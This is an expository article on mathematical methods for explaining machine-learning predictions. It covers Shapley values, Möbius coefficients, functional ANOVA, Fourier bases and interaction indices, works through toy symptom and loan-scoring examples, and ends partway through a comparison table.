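# Explaining machine-learning models by mathematical analysis: attributions, high-order interactions and their limits

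## What an analytic explanation is, and what it is meant to replace

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to state why a model produced its output. The most accurate models are often neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, or collections of hundreds of decision trees, and both are too large for a person to find the reason by reading them. A loan officer or doctor who consults such a model gets only a score. Over the past decade, researchers have proposed dozens of methods for explaining these outputs. One family of methods calculates how much each part of an input, and each combination of parts, contributed to one prediction. The calculation uses the model's weights, derivatives, tree structure or outputs on altered inputs. Supporters offer these methods as a replacement for explanations that depend on a person's visual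 judgment or choice of settings.

### Features, baselines and masking

Mathematically, a model is a function f that takes a list of inputs and returns a number. A toy example, adapted from a small decision tree in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), has two yes/no inputs, fever and cough. It returns a disease risk of 80 when the patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise.

A *feature* is one input unit that the explanation treats as a whole, such as the fever entry here, a table column, a word in a review, or a patch of an image. An *attribution* is the number an explanation assigns to one feature as its contribution to one prediction, such as 40 of the 80 points for fever.

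A feature's contribution only makes sense relative to a comparison. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The *baseline* is the reference input that represents the absence of features. For the toy model it could be a patient with neither symptom; for object recognition a common choice is an all-black image. *Masking* means replacing some features with their baseline values and recomputing the model's output. Masking the cough of a patient who has both symptoms lowers the risk from 80 to 0. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 published methods are all based on simulating the removal of features, as masking does. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they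 are used to analyse, and how they summarise the results as scores.

Masking every subset of features gives a table of outputs called the *value function*. Its entry v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. For the toy model, v(∅) = 0, v({fever}) = 0, v({cough}) = 0 and v({fever, cough}) = 80. With n features the table has 2ⁿ entries, so 20 features give more than a million.

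The table can also be filled in by averaging over the data instead of using a single baseline patient. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) describes two widely used versions, in which v(S) is the model's average output with the features in S held at the values of the case being explained. If the four combinations of fever and cough are equally common, the toy model's average output is 20, so the total to be explained is 60 points, compared with 80 for the symptom-free baseline.

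### Where one score per feature goes wrong

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a popular way to turn the value function into one score per feature. A feature's score is the change in output when it is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time to the baseline. Under the toy model's AND rule, the output rises by 80 points when the second symptom is added, whichever one that is, so each symptom scores 40.

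Here is the same calculation for five different rules, always for a patient with both symptoms and against a baseline with neither:

| Rule | Neither | Fever only | Cough only | Both | Score of fever | Score of cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (40 points per symptom) | 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| AND (80 if both) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| OR (80 if at least one) | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
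| XOR (80 if exactly one) | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant (ignores both) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The additive, AND and OR rules get identical scores. But if the cough clears up, the risk falls to 40 under the additive rule and to 0 under AND, and stays at 80 under OR. A doctor who has only the pair (40, 40) cannot tell which of these to expect.

XOR ("exclusive or") is worse. Each symptom raises the risk by 80 points if it is added first and lowers it by 80 if it is added second, so its average contribution is zero. The scores are therefore the same as for a model that gives every patient the same risk, although under XOR changing either symptom alone always moves the risk by 80 points. XOR also causes trouble for scores that summarise a whole dataset. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) gives an example with two independent coin-flip features and an outcome equal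 to their XOR. Neither feature alone predicts the outcome better than guessing, and the importance score in XGBoost, a popular library for tree models, assigns all the importance to one of them, although they matter equally.

Rules that mix separate and joint effects can similarly hide differences between features. In an example from *Shapley Sets* (2023), the model is X₁ + 2X₂X₃, every feature averages zero, and the input is (1, 1, 1). All three features score 1, even though setting X₁ to zero lowers the prediction by 1 and setting X₂ to zero lowers it by 2.

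The equal split is still a sensible way to divide credit, though it leaves out how the features work together. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports that when 34 people divided the 60-point rise in the AND example between fever and cough, the most common answer was half each.

The obvious remedy is to give the pair its own score. An *interaction* is the part of a prediction that belongs to a group of features jointly and not to any smaller group. Its *order* is the number of features in the group, and interactions of order three or more are called high-order. In the AND rule, all 80 points are an interaction of order two. In *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) give "not good" in a film review as an everyday example of order two. Their image example is a dog's ears, nose and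 eyes, which together support the label "dog" and form an interaction of order three if each is a single patch. They criticize the most popular explanation methods for scoring features only one at a time.

### What counts as subjective

The word "subjective" covers several complaints about other methods, and they differ in how serious they are.

The oldest concerns saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by its computed importance. People tend to accept a map that highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output end and working down. A map that explains what the network learned should degrade, but the maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and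 Guided GradCAM, did not change at all. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks memorised their training images and could only guess on new ones. Many methods still produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for such a network, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts, and only two of the tested methods fully passed both checks. A plain edge detector, which has no access to any network, produces very similar pictures.

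In that study, Integrated Gradients, which computes attributions from derivatives along a line from the baseline to the input, still showed a visible outline of the bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized. Yet the rank correlation between the original and new signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Computing attributions from a formula is therefore little protection against being misled if people judge the resulting map by eye, as they often do. Enouen and Liu note in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability* that saliency maps remain a default tool in much of computer vision.

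Another complaint is that someone has to choose an explanation method's settings. LIME, which Ribeiro and Singh presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains one prediction by fitting a simple local surrogate for the model. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) breaks the method into four steps: divide the input into features, make many randomly masked copies, fit a linear model to the outputs on those copies, and present its coefficients as the explanation. The fit weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original, so closer copies count for more. The setting to be chosen here is σ, the kernel width, which determines how large a neighbourhood counts as local.

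The toy model shows how much hangs on it. Take the AND rule, use all four masked copies and add no further penalty to the fit. D² is then just the number of masked symptoms, and the algebra gives each symptom the coefficient

80 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)).

For the same model and patient, the cough contributes 45 points at σ = 2, 58 at σ = 1 and 79 at σ = 0.5. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on a German credit dataset with 1,000 cases and 20 features, then ran LIME with a standard width σ and again with half that width. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign, so a feature that had counted in an applicant's favour now counted against them, or the reverse. There is also no safe way to find the right width in advance. According to *Green LIME* (2025), a reasonable width is difficult or even impossible to specify when the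 shape of the model's decision surface is unclear, which is the usual reason for wanting an explanation. Repeated runs can also disagree because LIME draws its masked copies at random. Drawing more copies reduces this noise but does not help with choosing σ.

The last complaint is that some explanations depend on names or examples that a person chooses, and another person might choose others. Some researchers explain a neural network through its internal units, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. In feature visualisation, a computer searches for an image that drives a chosen unit as high as possible, and a person looks at the result and decides that the unit detects, say, dog snouts. TCAV, another method for image networks, calculates a direction in the network's internal space that corresponds to a concept, which the user defines by supplying sample images.

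### Formulas in place of choices

In this report, an explanation method is *analytic* if a formula determines its output from the model, the input and settings such as the baseline. Two analysts who use the same model, input and settings therefore get the same numbers, apart from any sampling error. There is usually also a theorem about the properties these numbers must have, for example that they add up to the prediction minus the baseline output.

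Researchers turned to theorems partly because attributions are hard to test. Sundararajan and colleagues tried to design experiments that would show whether an attribution is right, but could not separate three possible causes of a failed test. If masking the top-ranked pixels does not lower the score, the attribution may be wrong, the model may be behaving badly, or the masked image may be so unnatural that the model's output on it means little. So they listed properties that any acceptable method should have, called them axioms, and looked for a method that has them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the same approach to explanations that give each feature one score and add the scores up. The Shapley value is the only such explanation that has the three properties they require.

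Unlike a heat map, a theorem of this kind can be refuted by a counterexample. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that counterexamples were found to the original proof that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind, and proves four replacements.

Still, LIME is closer to the analytic methods than it sounds. Once the masked copies and the width are fixed, LIME is a formula too, but it lacks a reason for the width. Lundberg and Lee, who say that LIME's choices "are made heuristically", derived a weighting of the masked copies under which LIME's regression returns the Shapley values exactly. Their theorem determines the weighting, which users previously had to choose, but users still have to choose a baseline. With a feverish patient as the baseline, all 80 points in the toy model go to the cough.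 Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

Analytic methods also differ in the access they need. *Model-specific* methods use the model's internals (its weights, its derivatives or the splits in its trees). *Model-agnostic* methods only feed in masked inputs and collect the outputs, so they work on any model, including one that a company offers only through a web service. Because they use only the outputs, they also always give identical explanations for two models with identical outputs.

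Explaining a model only by querying it can take many runs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so adding them one at a time takes 10,000 runs for each order, and averaging over orders takes more. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that Integrated Gradients needs only 20 to 300 derivative calculations, because each one covers every pixel at once. However, methods that use a model's internals can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function with different wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this for DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards from layer to layer. Ordinary derivatives don't have this problem, because the derivative of a function does not depend on how a network implements it.

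The claim to test, then, is that analytic methods capture interactions, high-order ones included, without an analyst's judgement. It joins two ideas that began apart: Sundararajan and colleagues wanted axioms in place of empirical judging, but said that their own method does not address interactions. A strong form of the claim appears in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023), which builds on a proof by Li and Zhang. For any model and any input, there are numbers I_and and I_or, one of each for every group L of features, that reproduce the output on all 2ⁿ masked inputs:

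v(S) = v(∅) + Σ I_and(L) over non-empty groups L contained in S + Σ I_or(L) over groups L that share at least one feature with S.

An AND term switches on when the whole group is present, an OR term when any member is.

The formula can always match the model's outputs exactly, but it has almost twice as many adjustable terms as there are outputs to match, so many different sets of interactions fit the same model perfectly. For example, the OR rule for fever and cough can be written as a single OR term of 80 or as three AND terms: 80 for fever, 80 for cough and −80 for the pair. A perfect fit therefore tells us little about the model unless we have a reason other than taste to choose one set of terms. The set must also be small enough to be useful, since a doctor can't use an explanation that needs a million terms.

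## Splitting a prediction into main effects and interactions

If an explanation uses only AND terms, just one set of values for those terms reproduces the model's output on every masked input. Mathematicians and game theorists worked with these values decades before anyone used them to explain machine-learning models.

### A loan-scoring rule

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three yes/no features: a steady income (feature 1), a clean repayment record (feature 2) and savings (feature 3). Banks must give reasons when they decline an application. *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (Hu and Wang, 2023) recommends comparing the applicant with a baseline to find those reasons.

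The baseline applicant has no steady income, savings or clean record, and scores 0. Nobody scores above 0 without a steady income. An applicant with only a steady income scores 10, and adding savings doesn't change that. An applicant with a steady income and a clean record but no savings scores 30. The applicant whose score we want to explain has all three and scores 60.

### From discrete derivatives to Möbius coefficients

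Adding feature i to a set T changes the output by v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T). A clean record adds nothing for an applicant who has no other feature, and 20 points for one with a steady income. To measure how two features interact, take the effect of adding both and subtract the effect of adding each one alone:

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

For income and a clean record this is 30 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 20 if the applicant has no savings, and 60 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 50 if the applicant has savings. Savings therefore change the way the other two features interact, by 30 points, and those 30 points are the interaction of all three. The same subtraction works for a set S of any size and gives the *discrete derivative* of S in the presence of T, where T shares no features with S:

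Δ_S(T) = Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(T ∪ L).

Here |S| is the number of features in S. An output gets a plus sign if L leaves out an even number of the features in S, and a minus sign otherwise.

The *Möbius coefficient* m(S) is the discrete derivative with all other features masked, so that T is empty:

m(S) = Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(L).

In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) also define the opposite version, in which all other features are present. For income and a clean record, this version gives 50 instead of 20. Game theorists call m(S) the Harsanyi dividend, and Enouen and Liu list other names for it, including "synergy function" and "purified value function".

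The loan rule has eight coefficients:

| Set S | v(S) | Calculation | m(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} income | 10 | 10 − 0 | 10 |
| {2} record | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| {3} savings | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 30 | 30 − 10 − 0 + 0 | 20 |
| {1, 3} | 10 | 10 − 10 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 60 | 60 − 30 − 10 − 0 + 10 + 0 + 0 − 0 | 30 |

If x₁, x₂ and x₃ equal 1 for a feature that is present and 0 otherwise, the score is 10x₁ + 20x₁x₂ + 30x₁x₂x₃. Half of the applicant's 60 points depend on having all three features. Without one feature, the applicant would lose all the points from terms that contain it: 30 for savings, 50 for the record and 60 for income.

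Möbius coefficients also distinguish the fever and cough rules that had identical Shapley values. The coefficients for fever, cough and the pair are 40, 40 and 0 for the additive rule, and 0, 0 and 80 for AND. For OR they are 80, 80 and −80, the three AND terms given earlier. The −80 means the symptoms are partly redundant, so together they add less than the sum of their separate effects. XOR, which had the same Shapley values as a constant model, has coefficients of 80, 80 and −160.

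### Why the coefficients are exact and unique

The coefficients of all sets inside T add up to v(T), for every T:

v(T) = Σ over S ⊆ T of m(S).

The proof takes a few steps.

1. Replace each m(S) on the right by its definition. The result is a long sum of outputs v(L), with plus and minus signs, for sets L inside T.
2. Collect all copies of one output v(L). There is one copy for every set S that contains L and lies inside T, and its sign is (−1)^(|S|−|L|).
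3. If L is T itself, the only such S is T. So v(T) appears once, with a plus sign.
4. If L is smaller than T, pick a feature i that is in T but not in L. Group the sets S into pairs that differ only in whether they contain i. The two sets in a pair differ in size by one, so their copies of v(L) have opposite signs and cancel.
5. Only v(T) is left.

To show uniqueness, suppose the numbers a(S) also add up to every output. The equation for the empty set gives a(∅) = v(∅), and the equation for one feature then gives a({i}) = v({i}) − a(∅). For pairs, triples and larger sets in turn, each equation has a single unknown, because the equations for smaller sets have already determined the other terms. The Möbius coefficients are therefore the only solution.

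The solution is unique only for a given value function, and so for a given baseline.

### Functional ANOVA

For a feature such as age, no single value obviously means "absent", and an analyst may prefer to compare an applicant with the whole population. Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) does this by splitting the model itself into a constant, a function of each feature, a function of each pair, and so on:

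f(x) = f_∅ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + … + f_{1…n}(x).

The pieces are curves and surfaces, and their heights at one applicant's values explain that applicant's score. Enouen and Liu trace the idea to Ronald Fisher's 1925 work on agricultural experiments. Experiments were so expensive then that researchers often ignored interactions among three or more factors or assumed they were zero.

The split is arbitrary without further conditions. In an absurd example from the textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition*, the main effect of x₁ is 2x₁ plus the number of shoes you own, and the highest-order interaction cancels the resulting error, so the pieces still add up exactly to the model.

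To exclude such splits, statisticians require *hierarchical orthogonality*: f_S must be uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its own features. In other words, if you know only some of the features in S, or none, your best guess for f_S is zero. For independent features, the only solution is

f_S(x) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) E[f(X) | X_T = x_T],

which is the Möbius formula again, with the data average E[f(X) | X_T = x_T] as v(T). Fumagalli and colleagues point out that both formulas are cases of one inversion theorem, which Gian-Carlo Rota published in 1964.

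The numbers can be very different from those for a single baseline. Suppose half of all applicants have each loan feature, independently of the others. The average score is then 13.75, and the average among applicants with a steady income is 27.5. The difference, 13.75, is the main effect of income for our applicant. A clean record had a Möbius coefficient of 0 against the empty baseline, but its main effect is 8.75 because half of all applicants have a steady income, which makes the record count. The interaction of all three features shrinks from 30 to 3.75. All eight pieces are now nonzero, and they still add up to 60.

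For independent features, the variance of the model's output is the sum of the variances of the pieces. In the loan rule, main effects account for 70% of the variance, pairs for 26% and the triple for less than 4%. Yet the triple supplies half of this applicant's score when we compare them with an applicant who has nothing. In experiments on several datasets, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (*Generalized Functional ANOVA*, 2026) found that main effects and pairs often capture most of the variance in a model's output. High-order interactions may still decide individual cases.

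### What correlated features do

Correlation between features can produce an interaction in the explanation even when the model has none. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. We want to explain the case x₁ = x₂ = 1, whose output is 2. Among cases with x₁ = 1, the average of x₂ is 0.5, so the formula above gives x₁ a main effect of 1.5, and x₂ gets the same by symmetry. The main effects add up to 3, so the formula adds an interaction of −1 to match the output. A reader could easily mistake this for an interaction in the model, which only adds the two features.

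One remedy is to average over x₂ as if it were independent of x₁. Both main effects are then 1, and the interaction is 0. But this means running the model on combinations that rarely occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, where its outputs may mean little.

Giles Hooker's generalized functional ANOVA (2007) keeps the real distribution and imposes hierarchical orthogonality directly. For x₁ + x₂ it also gives 1, 1 and 0, but the variances of the pieces no longer add up to the variance of the output. The output has a variance of 3, each main effect accounts for 1, and the remaining 1 comes from the correlation and belongs to neither feature. The pieces also have no simple formula, and they depend on one another, so they must be solved for together.

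The solution is unique only if the data cover the space of possible inputs well enough. For continuous features, Ferrere and colleagues assume that the probability density stays above some positive minimum everywhere in a box. Under that assumption, they derive explicit building blocks for each piece, so only the blocks' coefficients need to be estimated.

For categorical features, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact solution that is practical up to about 10,000 combinations of feature values. The solution is unique when every combination can occur. Suppose instead that exactly the applicants with savings have a steady income. Adding ten points for income then gives every applicant the same score as adding ten points for savings, so no calculation can determine which of the two the model rewards. In such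 cases Ferrere and colleagues favour the simplest decomposition, with mostly low-order terms, a reasonable preference that does not follow from the conditions.

### An early measure: the H-statistic

In 2008 Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed a single number for the strength of an interaction across a whole dataset. Their H-statistic, from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), uses *partial dependence*: fix the chosen features, let the others take each combination of values in the data, and average the outputs. Let F_j, F_k and F_jk be the partial dependence on feature j, on feature k and on both, each shifted to average zero. Then

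H²_jk = Σ [F_jk − F_j − F_k]² / Σ F_jk²,

where the sums run over the cases in the data. H² is the fraction of the pair's joint effect that the separate effects do not capture. The version for three features has F_jkl − F_jk − F_jl − F_kl + F_j + F_k + F_l in the numerator, the same alternating pattern as in the Möbius coefficient.

With independent, equally common features, the loan rule gives H² = 0.22 for income and record, 0.06 for income and savings, and 0.13 for record and savings. The last two interactions have the same variance, but H² is twice as high for record and savings only because the denominator, the variance of their joint effect, is smaller. The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* warns that H can be very large for pairs of features that hardly matter to the model. Friedman and Popescu recognized this and suggested dividing by the variance of the whole model when only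 influential interactions are of interest.

Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy may have encountered this weakness in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018). They trained a model on artificial data with a known interaction between features 1 and 2. The H-statistic missed that interaction and was highest for features 8 and 9 and for features 7 and 10, although none of these four features affects the outcome. Small denominators are a likely reason. The trained model may also have learned interactions that the true function lacks.

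Friedman and Popescu explain that when the relationship between a feature and the outcome is curved, a model can imitate the curve with interactions between that feature and others that correlate with it. They therefore recommend comparing H with the values it reaches by chance when the model is retrained many times on artificial outcomes generated without interactions. Even without the retraining, H is slow to compute. A single pair of features can take 2N² runs of the model for N cases, or two million runs for 1,000 cases.

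### The Fourier basis

AND terms are one possible set of building blocks, or *basis*, for a value function. Another consists of parity functions. The parity function of a set S equals +1 when an even number of the features in S are present and −1 when an odd number are. The *Fourier coefficients* F(S) are the weights with which the parity functions add up to the model's outputs:

v(T) = Σ over all S of (−1)^(|S∩T|) F(S),

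F(S) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ over all T of (−1)^(|S∩T|) v(T).

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, use these coefficients to explain the outputs of large language models on masked text.

For F({1}) in the loan rule, the four sets without income have outputs of 0, and the four sets with income have a minus sign and outputs that add up to 110. So F({1}) = −110/8 = −13.75. The minus sign arises because parity is −1 when income is present, so a negative coefficient here means that income raises the score. For all three features,

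F({1, 2, 3}) = (−10 + 30 + 10 − 60)/8 = −3.75.

Apart from their signs, these numbers match those from functional ANOVA with equally common features. The match is exact in general because, as Ferrere and colleagues note, the Fourier decomposition is functional ANOVA for independent fair-coin inputs. They add that real data rarely meet this condition. But the masks do meet it when an analyst masks each feature at random with probability one half.

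All eight Fourier coefficients of the loan rule are nonzero, but only three of its Möbius coefficients are. This is because an AND of d features expands into 2^d parity terms. If χ_i is the parity of feature i alone, then x_i = (1 − χ_i)/2, and the AND is a product of d such factors. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, give this expansion as the reason to use the AND basis for functions built from ANDs.

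A function can also have few nonzero Fourier coefficients but many nonzero Möbius coefficients. Since χ_i = 1 − 2x_i, a parity function of ten features has one nonzero Fourier coefficient and 1,024 nonzero Möbius coefficients. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) derives the formulas for converting between the two bases. By these formulas, the Möbius coefficient for all ten features is 1,024 times as large as the Fourier coefficient. So whether a model has only a few interactions depends on the basis.

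The two bases also produce different errors when an analyst drops terms. Parity functions are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero over all masked inputs. AND terms overlap, because whenever x₁x₂x₃ equals 1, x₁ and x₁x₂ do too. If we keep only main effects and pairs for the loan rule, the shortened Fourier sum gives our applicant 56.25 points instead of 60, and it is also off by 3.75 on each of the other seven masked inputs. The shortened Möbius sum is exact on those seven but gives our applicant 30.

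The *faithfulness* of an explanation is how closely it reproduces the model's outputs on masked inputs. Researchers often measure it by R², the fraction of the variation in those outputs that the explanation accounts for. The Fourier version has an R² of 0.96 and the Möbius version 0.72, but the Möbius version is the better guide to what happens to an applicant with one or two of the features.

### The cost of a full decomposition

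Both bases have 2ⁿ coefficients for n features, and computing all of them exactly takes an output for every masked input:

| Features | Coefficients | Pairs | Triples | Time at a million model runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 | 120 | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 | 1,140 | 1 second |
| 100 | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 4,950 | 161,700 | 40 million billion years |

If each word is a feature, a short paragraph of text has about a hundred features, and large language models run far fewer than a million times per second. The limit can be well below a hundred features. In *Unlocking the Game*, Mohammadi, Tiddi and Ten Teije estimated Möbius coefficients by regression. The plain version of their method could not handle more than 13 features, so they had to reformulate the problem to go further.

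Capping the order reduces the number of model runs needed, because m(S) depends only on outputs for subsets of S. With 100 features, computing all coefficients up to order three takes 166,751 runs, and computing all those up to order five takes about 79 million. The cap omits nothing if the model has no higher-order interactions. Hu and Wang give the example of a collection of decision trees at most four splits deep, which cannot contain an interaction of more than four features. In other models, the missing terms can be as large as the 30 points in the loan rule.

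The other hope is that nearly all coefficients are zero. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, 2024) describes an algorithm for this case. Under certain assumptions about the coefficients, it finds K nonzero Möbius coefficients among n features using a number of model runs proportional to K × n. For 100 nonzero coefficients and 100 features, K × n is 10,000.

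## Sharing interactions out: Shapley values and interaction indices

Even if we found all 100 nonzero Möbius coefficients of a model with 100 features, a loan applicant couldn't do much with the list. Most explanations therefore report scores only for single features, or for single features and pairs, which requires a rule for sharing out the effects of larger groups. Researchers have proposed several rules, which give different scores even for the loan example, where only three coefficients are nonzero: 10 for income, 20 for income and record together, and 30 for all three features.

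### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide what a group of players earn together. In machine learning the features are the players, and v(S) is what the group S earns. Written as a formula, feature i's average contribution over all orders is:

φ_i = Σ over T without i of [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)].

The factor in front is the fraction of the n! orders in which the features in T, and no others, come before i. In the loan rule, savings add 30 points when they come last and nothing otherwise. They come last in two of the six orders, so their score is 10. The same calculation gives 30 for income and 20 for the record.

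The case for this average rests on four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline output.
- *Symmetry*: two features get the same score if adding either one always has the same effect.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never changes the output scores zero.
- *Linearity*: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

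The Shapley value is the only score that satisfies all four. With Möbius coefficients, the proof is short.

1. The value function is a sum of AND terms, one for each group S and worth m(S). By linearity, we can score each term separately and add the results.
2. Features outside S never change this term, so they score zero.
3. The features in S are interchangeable, so they get equal scores.
4. By efficiency these scores add up to m(S), so each one is m(S)/|S|.

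This gives a second formula for the Shapley value, in which the members of each group split its coefficient equally:

φ_i = Σ over S containing i of m(S)/|S|.

Income gets 10 + 20/2 + 30/3 = 30, the record gets 20/2 + 30/3 = 20, and savings get 30/3 = 10.

*On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* recounts that Shapley's theorem covered only superadditive games, in which two separate groups are worth at least as much together as the sum of their individual values. Many models break that condition. Under the OR rule, for example, fever and cough are worth 80 points each, but the pair is also worth only 80. The proof above works for any value function.

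### The Banzhaf value

John Banzhaf, who studied weighted voting in the 1960s, used a simpler average. The Banzhaf value averages what feature i adds to each possible set of the other features, giving every set the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Income adds 10, 30, 10 or 60 points, depending on which of the other two features the applicant has, so its Banzhaf value is 27.5. The record gets 17.5 and savings 7.5. All three values are twice the main effects that functional ANOVA gives when half of all applicants have each feature.

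The three values add up to 52.5 instead of 60, so the Banzhaf value is not efficient. It gives each member of S a share m(S)/2^(|S|−1) of the Möbius coefficient m(S). Each feature therefore gets 7.5 of the 30 points for the triple, which leaves 7.5 points unassigned.

In return, the Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that if we merge two features into one, the merged feature's value is the sum of the two original values. Suppose the lender stores the record and savings in a single column. The Banzhaf value of that column is 25, which is 17.5 + 7.5. Its Shapley value is also 25, but the separate Shapley values add up to 30. Under Shapley, merging the columns therefore moves five points to income, although no applicant's score has changed.

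### Scores for pairs and larger groups

An *interaction index* extends such scores from single features to groups. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write a whole family of indices as one formula, which they can also compute quickly for tree models:

I(S) = Σ over T sharing no features with S of p(T) × Δ_S(T).

Here Δ_S(T) is the discrete derivative from the previous section, which measures how the features in S interact when those in T are present. The indices in this family differ only in the weights p(T). In 1999 Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens derived the two best-known indices from axioms. The *Shapley interaction index* has the weights |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)!, and the *Banzhaf interaction index* gives every T the same weight, 1/2^(n−|S|). For single features, these indices reduce to the Shapley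 and Banzhaf values.

With three features, both indices score a pair by averaging its interaction when the third feature is present and when it is absent. Income and record interact by 20 points without savings and by 50 with savings, so the pair scores 35. The other two pairs score (0 + 30)/2 = 15 each.

Both indices satisfy the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms, plus a *recursive axiom*. As *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) explains, the interaction of a group containing j equals the interaction of the group without j when j is present, minus the same interaction when j is absent. For example, the record's Shapley value would be 35 if every applicant had a steady income and 0 if none did. The difference of 35 points is the pair's interaction.

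Neither index satisfies efficiency once it scores groups. The three Shapley values already add up to 60, and the pairs bring the total to 125.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) show in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that the excess grows with the size of the interaction. If a model is a single AND of n features, the Shapley interaction scores of its pairs add up to n/2 times the model's output. If an AND of ten features outputs 60 points, its pairwise scores add up to 300 points. This may not matter to someone who reads each score separately, as a measure of how much two features depend on each other on average, but it means the scores can't be shares of the prediction.

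### Why efficiency no longer settles the matter

The four Shapley axioms extend to groups of features, but they no longer determine a unique set of scores. In the loan rule's 30-point triple, symmetry requires the three features to get equal scores, a, and the three pairs to get equal scores, b. Efficiency requires 3a + 3b = 30, so a + b = 10. If we score only single features, there is no b, so a must be 10, which is the Shapley split. If we also score pairs, any a and b that sum to 10 satisfy the equation. Sarpong and Commey describe choosing an attribution method as choosing which axioms to retain, but in this example retaining all four does not determine the scores.

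Dhamdhere and colleagues set a = 0 in their *Shapley-Taylor index*, which scores groups of up to k features. Groups smaller than k keep exactly their own Möbius coefficients, and the coefficient of any group larger than k is split equally among its subsets of size k. The extra axiom, *interaction distribution*, rules out passing a joint effect down to groups smaller than k. For k = 2, each pair gets 10 of the 30 points and single features get none.

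Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, call that axiom less natural than Shapley's four. They choose the scores that best reproduce the model's outputs on masked inputs, where the reproduced output is the sum of the scores of all groups whose features are present. Their *Faith-Shap index* minimises

Σ over S of μ(S) × [v(S) − Σ of the scores of groups contained in S]²

while matching v exactly when all features are present and when none are. The weights are μ(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)], where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With scores for single features only, this is the weighted regression, mentioned earlier, that returns the Shapley values. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other index of this best-fit type satisfies all four axioms.

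We can do the fit for the triple by hand. The triple alone outputs 0 unless all three features are present. The scores predict a for an applicant with one feature, and 2a + b = a + 10 for an applicant with two. Both cases have the same total weight, so the best a minimises a² + (a + 10)², which gives a = −5 and b = 15.

Bordt and von Luxburg's *n-Shapley values* start from the Shapley values and add interactions one order at a time, correcting the lower-order scores at each step so that the total stays the same. Here n is the highest interaction order, not the number of features. At order 2, the method gives each pair its Shapley interaction index and subtracts half of that index from each member's score. Income's score falls from 30 to 30 − (35 + 15)/2 = 5. At higher orders, the corrections use a sequence of constants called the Bernoulli numbers.

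Here are the scores for the loan applicant at order 2:

| Index | Income | Record | Savings | Income and record | Income and savings | Record and savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 30 | 20 | 10 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 125 |
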